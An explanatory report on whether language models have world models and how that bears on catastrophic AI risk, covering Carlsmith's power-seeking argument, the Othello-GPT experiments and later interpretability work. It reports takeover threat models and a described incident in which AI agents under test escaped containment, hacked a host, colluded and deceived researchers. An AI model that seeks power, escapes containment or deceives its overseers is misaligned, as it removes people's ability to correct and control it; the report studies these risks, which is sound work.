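# Why the same world-model findings are cited both for and against catastrophic AI risk

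## One set of findings, opposite conclusions about risk

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text and then, usually, to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Although the network in its basic form receives only text, it may build an internal representation of what the text is about, such as where the pieces stand on a game board or who has the money in a story. Such a representation of the state of some domain is a world model if the network uses it to produce its outputs. The best-known example comes from Othello-GPT, a small network of the same type. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found a representation of the board inside it.

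Some people cite findings like these as grounds for alarm about catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Others accept the findings but are not alarmed. People who deny that language models have world models worth the name are also divided about the risk. Four prominent researchers between them hold all four combinations of these views.

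Andrew Ng, former head of the research group Google Brain, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, discussed AI risk in a recorded conversation in 2023. According to AIM's *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*, one hope in that conversation was that researchers would settle whether chatbots understand what they say and then converge in their views of the risks. The two men agreed about understanding. In *Does AI Understand the World?*, Ng (2023) wrote that Othello-GPT was compelling evidence of world models, that language models therefore understand the world "to some extent", and that Hinton shared this view. Hinton's own wording is stronger. *Can AGI Think?*, a post on a personal website, quotes him as saying that models learn to predict the next word by coming to "understand the world, because that's the only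 way to do it".

Hinton and Ng still disagreed about risk. When they shared a stage in Las Vegas in August 2026, Hinton called recent escapes of AI systems from their test environments "scary". *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Ng acknowledged the security problem but objected to the story that AI is "becoming a separate species that could take over the world". The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology's risk to jobs* reports that Ng complained of "fearmongering" at the same event, and that Hinton expects AI to surpass people at everything within 20 years, probably sooner. In a September interview summarised in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), Hinton went further, saying that an AI with a harmless assignment "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people".

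Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus both think that today's language models lack proper world models, but they reach different conclusions about risk. LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told an audience in April 2026 that today's systems manipulate language and so fool people into thinking they are smart (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He wants machines with what he calls "world models", which learn from video and spatial data to simulate cause and effect (Fortune, 2025). His view on extinction has hardly changed in three years. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) quotes him calling the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", and in October 2026 he said he was not worried "at all" (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*,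 2026). Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, concludes in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that leaving lives in the hands of such systems is "literally putting our lives at risk".

| Who | Claim about world models | Conclusion about risk | Premise that would link the two | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | Language models build world models. | Talk of an AI takeover exaggerates the danger. | A system can model the world without acquiring aims that set it against people. | Ng; Buntz |
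| Hinton | Language models understand the world. | AI could take control from people or get rid of them. | A capable system with almost any goal will derive subgoals that conflict with human control. | *Can AGI Think?*; Ma |
| LeCun | Language models lack an adequate world model. | They pose no threat of extinction. | Only a system with an adequate world model could overpower humanity. | Brown University; Forlini |
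| Marcus | Language models lack stable, updatable world models. | Relying on them endangers lives. | People will give unreliable systems work on which lives depend. | Marcus |

The fourth column is mostly reconstruction. Hinton has stated his premise, but the other three need something like the premises listed for their claims about world models to support their conclusions about risk. LeCun's row needs the most caution. He holds both the claim and the conclusion, but he told Forlini he wasn't worried because the recent incidents came from badly designed containment, which people can fix. But Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), a summary of an interview he gave in January, reports that he called agents built out of language models "a recipe for disaster".

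The conclusions also concern different dangers. Marcus's claim that a language model is unsafe to rely on is compatible with LeCun's claim that it will not exterminate anyone. Hinton and LeCun do contradict each other, though they gave similar descriptions of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents being tested by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" inside leaky enclosures. According to Ma, Hinton stressed that the agents had worked together and deceived the researchers, and complained that the main concern of such systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them". The two men disagree about whether competent engineers can contain such a system once it is much more capable, which has little to do with whether a model represents an Othello board.

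### Predicting the next token

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model by its training task, which is to estimate how likely each possible token is to come next in a text. A token is a character, a word or some other short string. In symbols, the model computes P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of the token at position t given all the tokens before it. Some models instead fill a gap using the text on both sides.

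Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is". The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. During training, a program checks which token came next in the source text and computes a penalty, −log P(correct token). The penalty is about 0.7 if the network gave the correct token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The program then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats the process on more text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes of text. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again.

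This procedure doesn't specify how the network arrives at its probabilities. Older systems, called n-gram models, counted which words tended to follow the previous few, usually five or fewer. Those counts are not enough for a passage such as "Marta put the key in the drawer, then changed her mind and moved it to her coat. An hour later she took the key out of her …" A network that tracked the key's location would predict "coat", and it could handle other stories about moved objects the same way. A network with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules (prefer the container that came up last, prefer things that people wear after "her"), might do nearly as well without tracking anything. The training penalty depends only on the predictions, so good predictions alone cannot show which of the two a network has learned. To find out, researchers have to look inside the network or find cases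 where the two would give different answers.

Bender and her co-authors wrote that a language model stitches together linguistic forms from its training data according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They argued that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that a model has no access to the meanings because its training data contain only the forms. They also cited tests of language understanding on which models had scored well by exploiting accidental cues, as researchers showed by removing the cues. Finally, they argued that readers supply part of the coherence they find in a model's output, because people habitually interpret language by guessing at the beliefs and intentions of whoever produced it, even when the producer is a machine.

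The "stochastic parrot" slogan denies that a language model has any intention to communicate, any model of the world or any model of the reader's mind. Othello-GPT is evidence about the second of these, which is why Ng cites it against the parrot picture. It is not evidence about whether a language model means anything by what it produces, since a list of Othello moves is not addressed to anyone. A person could accept every result about internal board states and still agree with Bender and colleagues that language models have no intention to communicate.

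They were also giving a warning, though about more immediate harms than extinction: stereotypes and abuse that models pick up from the web and spread further, fluent mistranslations that readers trust, and cheap text in bulk for people with bad intentions. They cite McGuffie and Newhouse's demonstration that GPT-3 could write as a conspiracy theorist, producing text that an extremist group could use to fill its message boards and make recruits feel that many others shared their views. None of these harms requires a world model, and several arise because people credit the system with an understanding that, in the authors' view, it does not have. So one of the best-known denials of world models was part of a warning, and Marcus's combination of views is less odd than the table may make it look.

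### Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe

The full argument that AI could cause a much larger disaster helps show what a world model could contribute to one. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out what he regards as the core of that argument in six premises about the period up to 2070, each conditional on those before it.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
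2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would seek it but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and together cause damage on the order of more than a trillion dollars.
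5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

The argument rests on the idea that power helps with nearly any objective. An agent that plans well and has the wrong objective therefore has a reason to acquire power and to resist people who try to take it away. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. He gave a probability of about 65% to the first premise, that it becomes possible to build such systems, and about 5% to the whole chain, so most of his doubt is about the later steps. He called the 5% estimate highly unstable and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

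The word "model" appears in the definitions behind the first premise. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. This definition covers only performance, not how the system works inside. Agentic planning, as Carlsmith defines it, means that a system has objectives, uses a model of the world to work out which actions would serve them, and carries those actions out. A system that plans this way also has strategic awareness if its models are broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Such a system could answer, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from turning it off.

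A world model is thus necessary for two of the three properties but sufficient for neither. Agentic planning also requires objectives and a process that selects actions for the outcomes they lead to. Strategic awareness requires a model of the right subject matter, and the system must use that model in planning. Carlsmith counts AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an agentic planner without strategic awareness, because it plans with a model that covers only the Go board. By his account, a system like GPT-3 might have much broader models, but it would still lack strategic awareness unless it used them to make plans. Even writing an excellent business plan on request would not be enough, unless the system produced the plan to promote its own objectives.

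His standard for "using a model" is also looser than the one used in experiments on Othello-GPT. The system only has to come close enough to planning with a model that people can predict its behaviour on that assumption, whatever algorithm or form of representation it uses. He notes that behaviour built out of heuristics may still qualify, so finding only a bag of heuristics in a network, rather than a tidy internal map, would not show that the network fails his definitions.

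Showing that a system lacks a world model would affect the argument more than showing that it has one. Finding a model still leaves the objectives, the planning, the capability and the five later premises to establish. Showing that a system has nothing that works like a model, even by the loose standard, would remove that system from the argument, but not its successors, because the first premise covers anything people could build by 2070. LeCun's own company, AMI Labs, is building world models, as Constantin (2026) notes in *'I think he's completely deluded'*. Showing that a system has no model would also not rule out harms that do not depend on power-seeking, which Carlsmith sets aside at the start.

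Between a result about a network's insides and a conclusion about catastrophe, then, people fill the gap with one or more of four inferences, and each needs its own test:

- From world model to understanding. Ng makes this inference with a hedge and Hinton with none. It matters to risk only if "understanding" adds something dangerous, or something protective, beyond the internal structure that the experiments detect.
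- From world model to goals. Here the thought is that a system which represents the world well enough will also come to pursue outcomes in it, whether training instils the goals or a user supplies them.
- From knowledge of human values to safety. Hinton's example, in Ma's report, is an AI with the task of reducing carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent one would get rid of the people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted the reduction so as to have a better world to live in. Whether it would then act on what it had realised is a further matter.
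- From missing world model to safety. This requires that the model really is missing, and that a system without one cannot do catastrophic harm, either by itself or in the hands of people who trust it too much.

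## What the Othello-GPT experiments showed

Each of these inferences starts from a claim about what is inside a network. Such a claim is hard to check with ordinary text, because nobody has a complete record of the world the text describes. It is easier to check with a board game, because anyone with the list of moves can work out what is on every square and then look for that information in the network.

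Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Black and White take turns placing a disc of their own colour on an empty square. A move is legal only if it traps one or more enemy discs in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs then change colour, and whoever has more discs at the end wins.

Rows run from A to H, top to bottom, and columns run from 1 to 8, left to right. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black moves first and plays E3. This traps the white disc on E4 between E3 and E5, so E4 turns black. White replies with D3, which traps the black disc on D4 between D3 and D5, so D4 turns white. White now has D3, D4 and D5, and Black has the three squares directly below them. Black's legal moves are C2, C3, C4, C5 and C6.

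The list of moves so far is "E3, D3". It doesn't include D4 or E4, though the discs on both squares have changed colour. To work out the position from the list, a player has to apply the flipping rule at every step, and late in a game one move can flip discs on the far side of the board.

### A network that received only lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) treated each game as a sentence in a language of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four centre squares, which are occupied from the start. The network processed each game in eight successive stages, called layers, and each layer produced 512 numbers for every move. The network had about 25 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

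Li and colleagues trained the network like an ordinary language model, except that it predicted the next move instead of the next piece of text. They gave it no board or rules. They didn't even specify that C4 is next to B4, since both squares were just entries in a vocabulary.

The main training set contained 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, so nothing in it rewarded good play or gave the network any aim to win. Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 140,000 human championship games. They tested both networks on games kept out of training and checked whether the move given the highest probability was legal. That move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the network trained on random games, 5.17% for the one trained on championship games, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

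A network could in principle do this by memorising games. Othello has far too many possible games for that, but Li and colleagues also tested it more directly. Black has four possible first moves, and they removed every game that began with one of them, C5, from the training data, which cut a quarter of the tree of possible games. A network trained on the rest still picked an illegal move only 0.02% of the time. As they acknowledge, it may have seen some of the same positions in training, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board. But it had not seen the same sequences of moves, so recall of whole games can't explain the result, though a large set of narrow rules about which moves tend to follow which others still might.

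### Reading the board with probes

Li and colleagues tested whether the network represented the board by training probes, which are small separate classifiers. They fed the network partial games and recorded the 512 numbers that a given layer produced at the latest move. They also worked out from the rules what was on every square. They trained each probe to predict from the 512 numbers whether a particular square was black, white or empty, while keeping the network itself fixed. They used 80% of the data for training and the other 20% to score the probes.

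The simplest kind of probe is linear. It multiplies each of the 512 numbers by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for "black", then does the same with different weights for "white" and "empty". Its answer is the option with the highest score. Linear probes did poorly. Their error rate was 20.4% at the best layer, compared with about 27% on a network with random parameters and about 47% for always answering "empty". Training had therefore made very little difference to what a linear probe could find.

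Li and colleagues next tried a two-layer nonlinear probe, which can combine conditions in ways that a weighted sum can't. The error rate fell to 1.7% at the best layer of the trained network but stayed around 26% on the random network.

This looks like good evidence that the network represents the board, but a probe that can learn complicated patterns may itself be working out the board. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains this problem in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. The board follows from the moves, so even if the network's internal activity were only a compressed list of moves, a powerful enough probe could learn to decode the list and work out each square. Training would push the probe to do this, because it is given the correct board, which the network never receives, as its target. The test on a random network partly answers this concern, since a random network also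 preserves some information about the moves and the probe couldn't do much with it. But the test doesn't show how much the probe was computing to get from the network's activity to the board, and Mitchell was unimpressed by the result for this reason.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg removed most of this doubt by changing the labels. Using the network that Li and colleagues had trained on random games, they trained a linear probe to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the current player's disc. A black disc is therefore "mine" on Black's turns and "yours" on White's. These labels suit a network that has to predict both players' moves, because the rules are the same for both once the colours are swapped.

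Algebra can explain why a linear probe failed with the old black and white labels. Let s be 1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let p be 1 if the current player is Black and −1 if White. The disc is black exactly when s × p = 1, which means s and p are both 1 or both −1. Suppose the network's activity contains s and p as separate quantities. A linear probe for colour then needs weights a, b and c that make a·s + b·p + c positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, and adding these gives c > 0. The two white cases require a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, and adding these gives c < 0, so no such weights exist. A nonlinear probe can combine s and p, and that may be all the nonlinear probe in the original study added.

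| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy, Li and colleagues | Best accuracy, Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, two layers | black, white, empty | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | not tried | 99.6% |

An accuracy of 99.6% per square means about one wrong square for every four boards. But the probe only computes a weighted sum, which is much too simple to work out a game's worth of flips, so the network must already have computed nearly all of the board state. Mitchell changed her mind at this point. She and some collaborators tried to disprove the claim but failed.

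Probes are also limited because they find only what researchers train them to look for. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) compares them with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into recurring features without labels chosen in advance. The paper reports that linear probes mainly detect features useful for classification, while the autoencoders give a more robust picture. The autoencoders also found features related to the stability of discs, which matters to good players because nobody can recapture a stable disc. So a successful probe for the board doesn't show everything the network represents.

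### Changing the board from inside

Even a perfect probe shows only that the network's activity correlates with the state of the board. The network might compute the board without using it to predict moves. To test this, researchers change the part of the activity that seems to represent the board and see whether the predicted moves change to match.

In the position after E3 and D3, White has D3, D4 and D5, and Black has the three squares below. The network should predict C2, C3, C4, C5 and C6. Suppose a researcher alters the network's activity so that D4 registers as black instead of white, but leaves the list of moves alone. On the altered board, C4 is no longer legal because the disc below it is already black. D2 and D6 become legal because a black disc on D2 would trap D3 against D4, and one on D6 would trap D5. The other four moves stay legal. If the network uses its representation of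 the board, it should drop C4 and add D2 and D6. If the representation is a by-product, the predictions should not change, since the input is still "E3, D3".

No sequence of legal moves could produce this altered board, because White's move to D3 had to flip at least one disc and D4 was the only one it could have flipped. Such a position can't have appeared in the network's training, which makes the test harder to pass by recalling examples.

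Li and colleagues made their edits with the nonlinear probe. They started from the network's activity x at the latest move and computed a penalty L for the mismatch between the probe's output and the board they wanted. They then changed x in small steps that reduced the penalty:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here α sets the size of the step. The method is the same one used to train a network, except that it adjusts the activity instead of the parameters. Editing a single layer wasn't enough, because later layers also take in information from earlier moves, which the edit doesn't change. In one example, the next layer changed the disc back to its original colour. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at every layer from a chosen starting point to the end, and got the best results by editing five layers.

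To score the network, they counted the legal moves on the altered board and took that many of the network's top predictions. Each illegal move among them counted as an error, as did each legal move left out. In the example above, six moves are legal after the edit. A network that ignored the edit would list the original five and one other square. It would usually make four errors by including C4 and the extra square and omitting D2 and D6.

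Li and colleagues tested 1,000 cases in which legal play could reach the altered position. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors per case, while its original predictions, scored against the altered board, averaged 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal play could reach the altered position, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. So the network applied what it had learned about which moves are legal to boards that can't occur in the game.

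They also used these edits to find which squares mattered for a particular prediction. In the network trained on random games, the important squares were almost always the ones that made the move legal, such as those holding the discs it would trap. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about how experts choose between legal moves.

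Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with a much simpler method. A linear probe associates each label for a square with a direction in the space of 512 numbers, so to change a disc from "yours" to "mine" they added some of the "mine" direction at each layer. The network then averaged 0.10 errors, against 2.72 with no edit. When they erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, it averaged 0.02, against 2.73. Step-by-step optimisation against a nonlinear probe is flexible, and might push the network into some odd state that happens to give the right answers. That explanation is less plausible when the edit only adds a direction the probe had already identified. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, recreated the linear probes and also reported nearly perfect edits.

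The board doesn't fully explain the network's moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the probes first gave the complete correct board with the layer at which the network first had the correct set of legal moves. From about the thirtieth move, the legal moves often came first. They suggest that the network can use simpler cues late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal. Yet when they edited the network's internal board in 1,000 late positions, its predictions still changed to match, with an average of 0.112 errors. The network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves and to keep using the board alongside the simpler cues.

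### A board computed by many small rules

The experiments so far don't explain how the network turns a list of moves into a board position. A person would set up the starting position and update it one move at a time. In 2024 a group of students in Neel Nanda's training programme looked at individual neurons and concluded that Othello-GPT probably uses a bag of heuristics instead.

One neuron implements roughly this rule: if the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who just moved. A4 is on the top edge of the board and the other three squares run down the column below it, so the rule is a guess that the new disc has trapped something in that column. The guess is often right, but it does not depend on the colours of the discs, and the new disc may have trapped a different line. In some cases where the rule gave the wrong answer,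 the students saw the network take longer to settle on the correct contents of the squares, as other rules in later layers outweighed the mistake. The rule also did not carry over to other parts of the board, whereas a single general procedure would treat a move at A5 like one at A4, shifted by one column.

The students found something similar on the output side. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal. For about three quarters of these, they found a neuron in the later layers that identified the pattern, or a group of patterns including it, almost perfectly. The network appears to encode the rules across hundreds of such neurons, each covering a few patterns around one square.

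This result is compatible with the earlier ones, though some people take it as a refutation. The probes and edits established that the network has a representation of the board and uses it. The students accepted this and asked how the network computes the representation. Even if it does so with many special-purpose rules, the representation can be accurate, and Othello-GPT still uses it to predict moves, so it has a world model in the sense used here.

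How the network tracks the board matters if the game changes. Mitchell points out that rules tied to particular squares would be hard to adapt to a board with ten rows and columns, whereas a person who knows Othello could start playing on one at once. She compares the network's method to Ptolemy's system of epicycles, which predicted the positions of planets fairly well by combining many circles, and concludes that there is still no strong evidence for abstract world models in language models. She defines "world model" more strictly than this report does, and much of the disagreement over Othello-GPT comes from this difference.

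The bag-of-heuristics result also has weaknesses as evidence. The students called it their best guess and said they couldn't rule out a single compact algorithm alongside the rules they had found. Mitchell noted that, as far as she knew, their report had not been peer-reviewed. It is also unclear what a compact algorithm would look like in such a network. A game can last 60 moves, and Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board one move at a time would take a layer for each move. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so any solution has to do much of the work in parallel. Even an ordinary program for finding legal moves would look like a mass of local checks if all its steps ran at once. If one short description could generate all the network's local rules ("make this check for every square and direction"), it would be fair to call the whole collection an algorithm. The neuron for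 A4 is evidence against this because its rule doesn't shift to other squares, but it is a small part of the network.

### The same test on seven models

Most of this work used one small network, so the results could have been peculiar to it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven models on Othello: GPT-2, T5, Bart, Flan-T5, Mistral, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They tried each model with and without previous training on ordinary language. The larger models have about seven billion parameters.

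After training on the full set of random games, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Models trained on less data did much worse, and after 2,000 random games, those without language training chose illegal moves between 36% and 74% of the time. Previous training on language often made the results worse, so the ability to track the game evidently came from Othello data rather than from anything the models had learned about board games from text.

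Yuan and Søgaard also had the models produce two moves in a row. The error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2% with the full set of random games, and between about 22% and 37% with the championship games. Finding a legal move doesn't require a plan, though they describe the test as a measure of longer-term planning. If a model had updated its board after its own first move, the second should be about as easy, and the error rate for random games should be below 0.2%. The gap suggests that near-perfect scores on single moves overstate how reliably these models keep track of a game.

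Yuan and Søgaard's main innovation was to compare models without probes. They worried that probes can pick up accidental correlations and reveal little about how a representation fits together as a whole. They borrowed a technique used to align the vocabularies of different languages. It takes the internal activity of two models on the same games, F₁ and F₂, and finds the linear map W that brings W·F₁ as close as possible to F₂. If the mapped activity matches well, the two models have organised the games in similar ways. The similarity scores ranged from 69% to 97%, including in tests where the mapping procedure had no information about which activity came from the same moment of the same game. Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence for an internal board than earlier studies provided.

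That claim is hard to accept as it stands. Two models could resemble each other because both represent the board or because both keep a similar record of the moves, and similarity scores don't distinguish these cases. Yuan and Søgaard also compared models trained on only 20,000 games. Those trained on random games still made illegal moves between 24% and 38% of the time, so their similarity didn't come from representing the position accurately. The abstract mentions accuracy of "up to 99%", which is higher than any of the similarity scores for pairs of models. The study does show that quite different architectures can learn to predict legal moves from lists of moves alone. The edits by Li, Nanda and their colleagues remain better evidence that a network uses an internal board, because they tested that claim directly.

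### From Othello to large language models

Othello-GPT shows that training on next-token prediction can produce a representation of the state behind the tokens, and that a network can use this representation to make its predictions. This refutes the claim that such training can never yield more than surface statistics. It is less clear how much of this happens in large language models. An Othello board has only 64 squares, each empty, black or white, and the lists of moves contain no mistakes, whereas the text that trains a language model is incomplete, often contradictory and sometimes false. Othello-GPT also has many parameters for a game whose rules fit on one page, which leaves it room for thousands of special cases. A language model has far more to represent for its size, which might push it towards more general methods or cruder ones.

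Some evidence from language models predates Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas, who further trained two language models on simple artificial texts and found at least weak traces of the situations the texts described. They also cite work by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, who found that the internal activity of the language model BERT partly reflected how colours resemble one another. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark applied linear probes to the Llama 2 family of language models. From the activity that a name produced, the probes could estimate where a place is on the map or when a historical figure lived. This extended the evidence from a single game board to real-world geography and history. But being able to read a location from a model's activity does not show that the model uses it, and a city's location is fixed, whereas a disc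 on D4 can change colour during the game.

Work on Anthropic's Claude models, published by Gurnee and colleagues in July 2026 as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offers a closer parallel to the Othello edits. The paper is about a theory of consciousness rather than world models. The theory holds that the brain has a "global workspace", a shared channel that makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something with a similar function in a language model, and took no position on whether the model has experiences.

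Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in activity at one layer would affect what the model produces later. They computed the derivative ∂h_final/∂h, where h is the activity at a middle layer and h_final is the activity at the last one, and averaged it over a thousand texts. Combined with the step that turns the last layer's activity into probabilities, this average gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Adding activity along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "spider" now or later. The lens can therefore list the words that the model's present activity favours, including words it doesn't go on to write. It can also swap one of these words for another.

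Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a model completing the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers 8. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens at the intermediate layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in those layers, the answer changed to 6. As with the altered disc on D4, editing the internal activity changed the output while the input stayed the same.

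In another experiment, researchers asked for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and used the same edit each time to replace "France" with "China". The answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Several computations drew on one representation and all gave answers that fit the new content, much as changing one disc in Othello makes some moves legal and others illegal.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the directions found by the lens affected the model's answers more than the rest of its representation did. They prompted the model to think of an item in some category, such as a sport, and swapped that item's direction for another's before the model named it. The replacement was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They then removed the part of each item's representation that the lens could account for and swapped only the remainder.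 This put the replacement in the top five in 5% of trials, although the remainder made up about 93% of the representation's variance.

These experiments provide evidence that a large language model can represent something its text is about and use that representation to reach an answer, which fits the working definition of a world model. They provide much less evidence of a connected representation like the Othello board, whose 64 squares make up one position and change together as the game proceeds. Each direction in the lens corresponds to a single token, such as "spider", but a model of a household, a company or a computer network would need many items with the right relations between them. Gurnee and colleagues also describe the lens as an approximate and incomplete guide to the underlying structure.

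Anthropic ran most of the experiments on its own models, so outside checks matter. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes one, Nanda's replication of some of the findings on a model with public parameters. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, call the work a landmark. Their reservations are about the comparison with human consciousness. They say, for example, that the model largely lacks the self-sustaining activity found in brains. They don't dispute that the edits changed the model's answers.

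One of the edits had a limit that matters to anyone looking for a single world model. Anthropic describes giving the model a passage in Spanish and replacing "Spanish" with "French" in its internal activity. When asked, the model then said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when it only had to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish.

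## What different people mean by "world model"

Two researchers could agree about everything that happened in the experiment with the Spanish passage and still disagree about whether the term "world model" applies. One could fairly report that the model represents the language and uses the representation, while the other could just as fairly report that the model keeps no single record of the language.

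Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. In lecture slides, Gu (2026) quotes the computer scientist Jitendra Malik, who complains that control theorists had been using the term "dynamics model" for such models since 1960 and that the new term has left people confused about which definition they are discussing. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) also notes the lack of a precise definition, and proposes one based on the hidden variables that generate a network's data. Five senses matter most in arguments about language models.

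### Five definitions

The Othello experiments looked for a state that researchers can read from a network and that the network uses. Three of the researchers behind Othello-GPT later turned this into a definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, imagine a robot vacuum cleaner. The living room, w, produces a camera image, x. A network turns the image into internal activity, z, and the activity into motor commands, y. Let φ(w) be a simplified description of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains a world model if some simple function g, usually a linear one, recovers this description from the activity:

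g(z) = φ(w)

A probe can succeed in trivial cases, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add conditions to exclude them. The model is "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers φ(w) directly from the image, and "emergent" only if none recovers it from the motor commands. It is "causal" if it determines some aspect of the output, so that changing the robot's position as encoded in the activity predictably changes its steering. A model that works only for some inputs is "local", and they suspect that no one will find more than local models in a general-purpose system.

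The "learned" condition is harder to meet than it looks, because counts of which words appear near each other already contain a rough linear map of some geography. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore want more work before they accept that the locations Gurnee and Tegmark extracted from Llama 2 reflect a learned world model.

Melanie Mitchell asks for a compact, abstract model that is easy to query. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, she describes human world models as compressed, causal and "simulatable", meaning that a person can run them forward to get predictions. She uses computer scientist Jacob Andreas's scale, which ranks models by the questions they can answer. For the solar system, the weakest model is a table of memorised answers. A map can show which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show where the planets will be tomorrow. Only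 a simulator that includes gravity can predict how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier. Mitchell compares a language model's ability to track who is doing what in a story to an orrery, and knows of little evidence that language models contain anything like a simulator. A vacuum cleaner would come close to her standard if it could work out whether moving the sofa would block its way to the door.

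Marcus uses "world model" to mean an explicit record, which he defines as "persistent, stable, updatable (and ideally up-to-date) internal representations" of a set of entities in some slice of the world. Most of his examples are ordinary software, such as a database of addresses or the board in a chess program. He also counts an ant's constantly updated estimate of its position, which lets it walk straight home. Nobody can point to the place where a language model keeps everything it has on a particular person, as a programmer can with the board in a chess program. Marcus blames the lack of such a record for unstable answers, such as ChatGPT's claim that the American actor Harry Shearer is British.

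LeCun means something that predicts the results of actions. According to Brown University, he defines a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and "an action that you imagine taking", and predicts the next state. In symbols:

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ)

Here sₜ is the state at time t, aₜ is the action and F is the world model. The slides for the same lecture, LeCun (2026), show how a system would plan with F by proposing a sequence of actions, predicting the outcome, comparing it with the task and searching for a better sequence. Gu defines a world model in much the same way, as the "model" in model-based reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards and predicts the effects of its actions. A robot vacuum cleaner with a perfect floor plan would lack a world model in this sense if it couldn't predict where a left turn would take it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately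 leave actions out of their definition, so a network could meet their definition but not LeCun's.

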